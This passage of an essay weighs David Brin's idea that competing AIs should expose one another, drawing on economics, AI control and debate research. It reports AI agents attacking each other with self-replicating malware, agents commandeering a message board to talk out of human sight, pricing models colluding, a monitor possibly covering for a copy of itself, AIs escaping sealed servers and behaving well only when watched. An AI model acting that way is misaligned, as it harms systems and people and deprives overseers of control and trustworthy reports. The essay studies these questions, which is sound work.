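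A lawyer who comments as donzelion replied that billionaires already disclose their assets to get credit but hide their intentions. John D. Rockefeller Jr.'s purchases around Jackson Hole, Wyoming, caused little trouble until the neighbours learned that he wanted the land for a national park. The same problem applies to AI, since a register of owners would show who owns a model but not what it can do. Brin's treaty also needs worldwide enforcement, which he calls impossible for a moratorium. But the treaty would work better than a moratorium if only some countries enforced it, because those countries could refuse to protect undeclared property in their courts, while a single laboratory that ignored a moratorium could defeat its purpose.

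### Public ownership and public competitors

Brin prefers regulated competition, in which leading AIs have separate identities and gain by exposing each other's faults. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, would rely more on democratic government. They want the United States to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies' stock market value turns out to be low. National laboratories would do the research under congressional oversight, and public utilities would run the data centres. Schneier and Sanders hope that replacing corporate competition with scientific cooperation will save the cost of duplicate training runs.

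Brin's theory suggests that some of this duplication is worthwhile, because a second team may notice what the first missed. The plan also depends on who governs. Commenters under the essay asked why anyone would hand these systems to the current administration. From the left, Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites can keep control of a publicly owned technology. However, nationalizing two companies would leave Google and others in business, so it would not create the monopoly that Feng wanted.

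The same writers have made a proposal that fits Brin's views much better. Schneier's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* describes a public option that would counterbalance corporate AI without replacing it. In June 2026 he and Sanders preferred this to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public fund that would own half the stock of the AI companies, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Bernie Sanders’ AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026). A public model would add a competitor with different owners, who would have different reasons to criticize the others. Under the senator's plan, the government would profit from the companies it is supposed to regulate.

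### How fair the present competition is

Several companies now sell advanced AI, which in some respects is the competition Brin asks for. Schneier and Sanders call the models "basically commodities", since the best ones perform alike and free alternatives hold prices down. Frey described a less competitive market in 2025, when he put the Microsoft and OpenAI alliance's share of the commercial market for language models at about 70 per cent.

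The companies are less independent than the number of products suggests. Most have relied on Nvidia's chips, and Frey notes that Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have all bought stakes in promising start-ups. A company that owns part of a rival, or sells to it, has less reason to expose the rival's faults. Frey adds that non-compete clauses stop engineers from taking their knowledge to new firms, and that established companies lobby for rules that newcomers cannot easily meet.

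Brin's standard also requires competitors to hold one another accountable by finding errors. The AI industry does this poorly, although it meets the standard fairly well on price. Customers can tell when a chatbot writes bad code, but neither they nor rival labs can easily inspect a model that its developer has not released. Outside oversight is also weak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, quotes an Axios report that the labs "police themselves".

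### Racing and dangerous access

Competition can also make companies careless. According to Schneier and Sanders, a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. Suppose a company expects steady income from a model for six months before rivals overtake it. If it delays the release by two months for more safety tests and its rivals do not wait, it loses a third of that income. Companies might therefore cut tests short even if they would all prefer longer ones.

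In 2023 a reader raised the arms-race problem with Brin and added that competitive games need rules and referees. Brin agreed "at all levels". Rules and referees are a good answer within one country, where a regulator can require the same tests of everyone so that caution no longer puts anyone at a disadvantage, but no regulator has power over both the United States and China. Schmidt suggested a more modest "no-surprise rule" to Gardels, under which each country would tell the other before it trained something completely new.

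The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises a harder objection in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from everyday materials. A few people among billions would have used them to destroy cities, and later criticism could not have undone the destruction. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued invention will eventually produce something that devastates civilization unless states acquire much stronger powers of policing and global governance.

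Dividing control makes this kind of danger worse. Suppose that each of ten developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of releasing something catastrophic. The chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent, so a single developer with the same failure rate would be much safer. Michael Timothy Bennett and Sean Welsh defend distributed control against Feng in Quillette's *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?*, arguing that many separate experiments usually correct more errors than one plan does. But they concede that as few people as possible should be able to reach a button that would end the world.

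Brin does not want AI to spread without limit, since the blob is one of the outcomes he fears. But he doesn't say how many developers would be enough to check one another without putting dangerous tools in the hands of reckless people. The answer probably varies with the danger. In computer security, the AI that finds a flaw can also help to repair it. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes an industry letter that predicts more numerous and more complicated attacks, but also a "defenders' window" in which to fix weaknesses that have built up for years. An engineered virus would be much harder to counter, because vaccinating people takes longer than updating software.

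### The withheld cryptography findings

In late 2026 the labs had to decide how much to disclose about a real danger. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher, because neither affected systems in use. The next findings were more serious. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but urged everyone to move to newer standards without the weaknesses, and planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

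Secrecy has a clear purpose here, because criminals could use a published attack at once, while banks, hospitals and governments would need months or years to replace their systems. But outsiders then have to trust the assurance that the threat is not immediate. The National Security Agency, which advises the public on replacing these systems, also breaks foreign codes, so it has mixed motives about which weaknesses become known. Reciprocal accountability would be easier to reconcile with secrecy if independent cryptographers could examine the findings in confidence and the labs set a date for publication, but the joint statement provides for neither.

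Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. Her reasons are that people come to trust cryptography when it survives attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the essay discloses, but her argument does not depend on that.

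The labs' statement cited her with approval, but the labs have since stopped the work. Mowshowitz reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause and that, according to Reuters, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all complied. This narrow moratorium was possible because, much as at Asilomar, the government had only a few known companies to persuade. Axios reports that one motive was fear that China could steal the work. A pause leaves less to steal, but it cannot stop Chinese researchers from finding the same weaknesses themselves, as two American labs have already done separately.

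## Whether institutions made for people can work for AIs

Brin wants AIs to police one another, as he thinks rival elites learned to do. Many researchers would rather build good behaviour into the machines. The best-known model is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require his fictional robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order. Brin wrote *Foundation's Triumph*, a novel that ties up the loose ends of Asimov's universe, and took from it the lesson that very intelligent beings become lawyers when laws constrain them. They interpret each rule to permit what they already wanted to do, and only other lawyers are quick enough to catch them. In Jacobs' *If When podcast interview with David Brin transcript* (2023), Brin says that people already know to hire their own lawyer when a clever one attacks them.

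He adds that companies have little reason to pay for deeply embedded rules, and that 6,000 years of preaching mostly improved people who were already inclined to behave. But he also says in the Jacobs interview that Wall Street firms embed rules requiring their trading programs to be aggressive, insatiable, amoral, relentless and secretive. If those rules hold, they weaken his argument, because they show that embedded rules can work, at least when the owner profits from them.

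The lawyer comparison also assumes a client who wants something the law forbids. Developers try to train AIs to want acceptable things, and if they succeeded, nobody would be looking for the loophole. In his January statement, Brin (2026) doubts that they can, because the training data contain countless examples of people behaving badly. That doubt is reasonable, but it also applies to his own plan, since an AI that can get round a rule against doing harm may also get round a scheme that rewards it with computing time for exposing harm. A trial also needs a judge, because two lawyers, however brilliant, can't settle a case by themselves.

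### Identity, rewards and offspring

In July 2023 Brin set out three conditions for useful rivalry. The most powerful AIs need incentives to become separate individuals, which he calls individuation. They also need rewards for "tattling" on each other, such as memory, processor time or resources in the physical world. Finally, he would let AIs reproduce, by dividing or by combining with others, if they grow more capable and behave well, so long as the offspring are small enough to keep the contest fair. He admits that this last part "could be tricky".

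Brin thinks individuation has to come first, because a program with no sense of itself has no motive to become anyone's champion. He wants researchers to find the equivalent of cell walls for AIs. His sample prize for exposing a plot against humanity is a quadrillion computing cycles, which a leading supercomputer performs in well under a second, so a real prize would have to be much larger. By 2026 he had a more practical proposal. According to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he wants every agent to carry a unique digital licence and "white hat" AIs to fight the bad ones. In his *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'* (2026), he would even reserve the word "I" for top AIs that have earned it by surviving each other's criticism.

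Brin objects to isolating AIs on sealed servers because it selects for those that can escape. He argues that some eventually will, and that all later AIs will descend from them. This is a good argument if escaped systems can find hardware and copy themselves. But selection would also act on the AIs he favours. If judges decide which AIs may reproduce, one that behaves well only when watched will leave as many descendants as a sincere one. He likes to say that we should be breeding dogs to hold off the wolves. People made dogs largely by controlling which animals bred, so the comparison supports controlled breeding more than open competition.

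### An AI reports a fraud

Suppose two AIs sell supplies to a hospital, and one reports that the other billed for 10,000 syringes but shipped 9,000. The hospital can check the report by counting boxes. If the report concerns a flaw hidden in software that none of the staff understand, the hospital needs another AI to verify it, and that AI must not share the seller's interests or blind spots.

Brin supports cash rewards for people who expose errors in science and proposes similar incentives for AIs, which someone would have to fund. American law offers a precedent in the False Claims Act, which usually gives people who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30 per cent of the money the government recovers. But an AI has no legal right to property, so its owner would collect the reward. The owner could also order the AI not to report a rival AI, perhaps because the rival's owner is a good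 customer.

The size of the reward matters less than the quality of the checking. Suppose a fund pays 100 to the first AI whose report it confirms and charges 10 for each report it rejects. If it wrongly confirms one invented accusation in five, a liar gains 12 on average (20 in rewards minus 8 in penalties). With a penalty of 30, the liar loses 4 on average, while an honest reporter whose evidence convinces the fund half the time still gains 35. But if the fund confirms only one true report in five, an honest reporter also loses 4 on average, and AIs stop reporting.

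If the fraud is worth 300 to the accused AI, the AI can buy the witness's silence for slightly more than 35. Silencing ten independent witnesses would cost over 350, more than the fraud is worth. This is the strongest form of Brin's case for rivalry. But if one owner controls all ten witnesses, a single bribe is enough, since the fund pays only once.

A rival might also fight back. Brin (2026), in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, quotes a TechCrunch account of an Anthropic test in which three Claude agents worked on the same software project with incompatible instructions and were not told about each other. They assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them and attacked with "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". Brin reads this as proof that AIs need incentives and accountability, and it does show how destructive a contest without rules can get. The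 test also suggests he is wrong to think rivalry depends on individuation, since the agents were all Claude and conflicting instructions were enough to set them against each other. Lasting identities would still help to establish who was responsible for the damage.

### What people have that AIs may lack

A court can hold a person responsible because he has one body and cannot easily start again as someone else. A single AI model may run as thousands of copies at once. Duncan Cairncross, commenting on Brin's May 2026 post, said he could not see how an AI would be an individual unless it ran on its own hardware. Brin could answer in part by pointing to corporations, which have no bodies but which the law treats as single parties, each with a name, assets and a record. A licence could make an AI a single party in the same way. It would have to specify whether one copy's fraud counts against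 the others. The fraud probably should count against them, because the copies share whatever disposition led to it.

Corporations also have owners and managers who fear losing money or going to prison, and an AI may have no comparable fear. The futurist Michael Anissimov objected to Brin that many possible minds would not care about an invitation to join society, because the human wish to belong evolved over millions of years of living in groups. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* grants this but replies that civilization offers such great advantages that joining would be an AI's only rational choice. Computing time is useful for almost any goal, so even an AI without social feelings might work for it. But the AI might also steal computing time, and trading for it is rational only while theft is likely to fail.

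Institutions made for people depend on those people being roughly equal. Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by trickery or with the help of others. People's abilities differ, but they all sleep, age and need allies. Nothing guarantees that AIs will stay as evenly matched. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin says he wants AIs to be independent and "relatively equal", but calls this difficult to arrange.

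Independence may be just as difficult. Different companies train their models on much the same text, so two models can make the same mistake without any contact between them, and giving each a licence number would not make them independent critics. Brin also cites a finding that language models passed traits, through hidden signals in the data, to models they were training, even when instructed not to.

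### Copies and runaway leaders

In 2023, Brin asked what happens if a being that can make endless copies of itself demands the vote. He proposes limits on reproduction, but he expects some AI to try flooding the world with offspring anyway. "Cheating is a law of nature", he writes, and at some point "you must trust your children". It is surprising that his argument ends with trust, since his theory is built on distrust of everyone's good intentions.

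Brin's answer to a system that pulls ahead is to give it equally clever rivals with a reason to stop it. But the rewards he proposes could create the gap. Suppose two AIs start with 10 units of computing power each, and the better detective grows by 20 per cent a round while the other grows by 10 per cent. After ten rounds they have about 62 and 26 units. Making the leader split into two would restore the balance, which is why reproduction matters so much to the scheme. But the two halves would inherit the same habits and might side with each other, and someone would have to be strong enough to force the split.

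Brin also replies, drawing on his novel *Existence*, that an AI might not want to design a smarter successor that would make it obsolete, and so might slow the race down. But it might equally see the successor as a continuation of itself.

### Collusion

Brin is impatient with people who assume that AIs will conspire, and asks why anyone would expect it. In August 2026, however, he allowed that agents can collaborate when they have prey to share. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a case of unplanned cooperation. Researchers found 18,000 posts by agents that had taken over a German message board to communicate during a web search task. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes the journalist Ezra Klein on other message boards, which agents had set up inside OpenAI's systems. Klein noted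 that none of the agents' messages asked the humans whether they wanted this. Nothing in either account suggests that agents would have been rewarded for informing on each other, so these episodes do not test Brin's plan, but they do suggest that AIs will not inform on each other by default.

The economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020) tested collusion more directly in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to keep prices high and to punish any rival that cut its price before gradually returning to the high price. Collusion weakened with more competitors but persisted even with four. On a scale where a firm would earn 100 under full competition and 200 under perfect collusion,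 two programs earned about 185 each, three about 164 and four about 156.

Language models do something similar. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Prices settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far above. GPT-4 is now an old model, but there is no obvious reason a more capable one would be worse at keeping prices high.

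Brin can point out that these agents had no incentive to expose one another. Competition authorities give people such an incentive by waiving penalties for the first cartel member to confess, and the policy has broken up many cartels. But it works because cartel members have a secret agreement to report. The pricing programs had made no agreement and exchanged no messages, so an informer could have reported only the prices, which everyone could already see.

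Deliberate collusion may be easier to catch. Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Sachan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Control*, used one copy of GPT-4 to check another's code for deliberate security holes. They also planted holes in some samples to discourage the checker from covering for the other copy. A checker that cannot distinguish the planted holes from the other copy's has to report them all or risk exposing its collusion. Brin's scheme could use the same method, though a trusted party would have to plant the evidence.

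### Can a weaker judge use the contest?

Brin acknowledges that humans may be too slow to follow any of this. He replies that rival AIs will want human allies, whose support could tip the balance between them, and that they would warn us about each other's tricks. He admits that this "sounds iffy" and asks whether anyone has a better idea. The argument works when the rivals are close in power. If two coalitions of AIs hold 49 and 48 per cent of the power and humans hold 3, both will seek human support, but neither needs it if the split is 67 to 30.

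People would also have to judge which AI was telling the truth. Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a language model read a story, then one argued for the right answer to a question about it and the other for a wrong answer. The judge could not read the story, but could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. When weaker language models were the judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent.

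This is encouraging for Brin, and copies of one model again made adequate opponents. But the judges lacked information that a quotation could supply, whereas people judging superhuman AI would lack ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel, Kramár and colleagues, 2024) included tasks in which the weaker judge saw everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. The hospital that cannot understand its software is closer to the position of the judge in those tasks.

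An AI could act as judge instead. Anthropic had 45 agents look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings, while a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. This resembles scientific peer review, except that the agents worked together and the judge was also an AI.

In March 2026, Brin came across a small contest between AIs over his own book, *Ailien Minds*. A reader, Richard Bliss, had ChatGPT review it, and Brin published the review with irritated notes. Bliss then gave Claude screenshots of the book, along with the review and Brin's notes, and asked for a critique. Claude wrote that ChatGPT had missed individuation entirely, and called its own critique a small instance of the adversarial process Brin recommends. Brin (2026), in *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds*, much preferred Claude's effort but conceded that the comparison "isn't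 exactly fair". Claude had seen Brin's complaints before making its own, as it disclosed, and Brin was the judge. Claude also overstated its charge that ChatGPT never mentioned adversarial testing, since ChatGPT had written of "competing systems auditing each other". Nobody gave ChatGPT a chance to reply. The anecdote is little evidence of what AIs would do with something at stake.

### The empty sky and the overmind

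If humans cannot impose these arrangements, AIs might choose them. In January 2026 Brin argued that any intelligent being would notice how creative diamond-shaped societies have been. He thinks AIs might be convinced by the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in a vast and old universe. Brin supposes that most of them slid into rigid hierarchies and stagnated. AIs that worked this out would reject the easy path of hierarchy and try the harder one. He addresses the argument to future AIs, which he expects to read his blog.

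The argument is ingenious, but the silence has many other possible explanations. Life may be extremely rare, the distances too great, or our searches too short. A single ruling AI could also decide that safety is worth stagnation, particularly as Brin concedes that open societies are less stable. Kings had the same choice, because what is good for a society's creativity isn't always good for its ruler. Brin admits that diversity is an "inconvenience" to an AI that already has a monopoly. He also suspects that AIs could easily divide themselves into units but would struggle to keep those units sincerely competing.

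Even willing competitors need rules, and Brin accepts that some entity has to write them. He calls it an "overmind" and wants "just barely enough" of it to supervise the contest. In his novel *Earth* he imagined a planetary consciousness wise enough to govern very lightly. He dislikes the monolithic overminds of older science fiction, which he thinks would crush diversity and dissent.

This brings back part of the central power Brin fears. A regulator is less dangerous than an owner, but the overmind must also enforce its rules against AIs that may be cleverer than any human. They can ignore it if it is weaker than they are, but if it is stronger than all of them together, only its own restraint keeps it from ruling them. An overmind that did its own enforcing would not need the soldiers and clerks whose refusal can restrain a human ruler. Brin's principles suggest dividing the work, so that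 one body writes the rules, another judges disputes and humans keep control of the electricity. He has not described such a constitution, and without one people would have to trust the overmind to regulate lightly.
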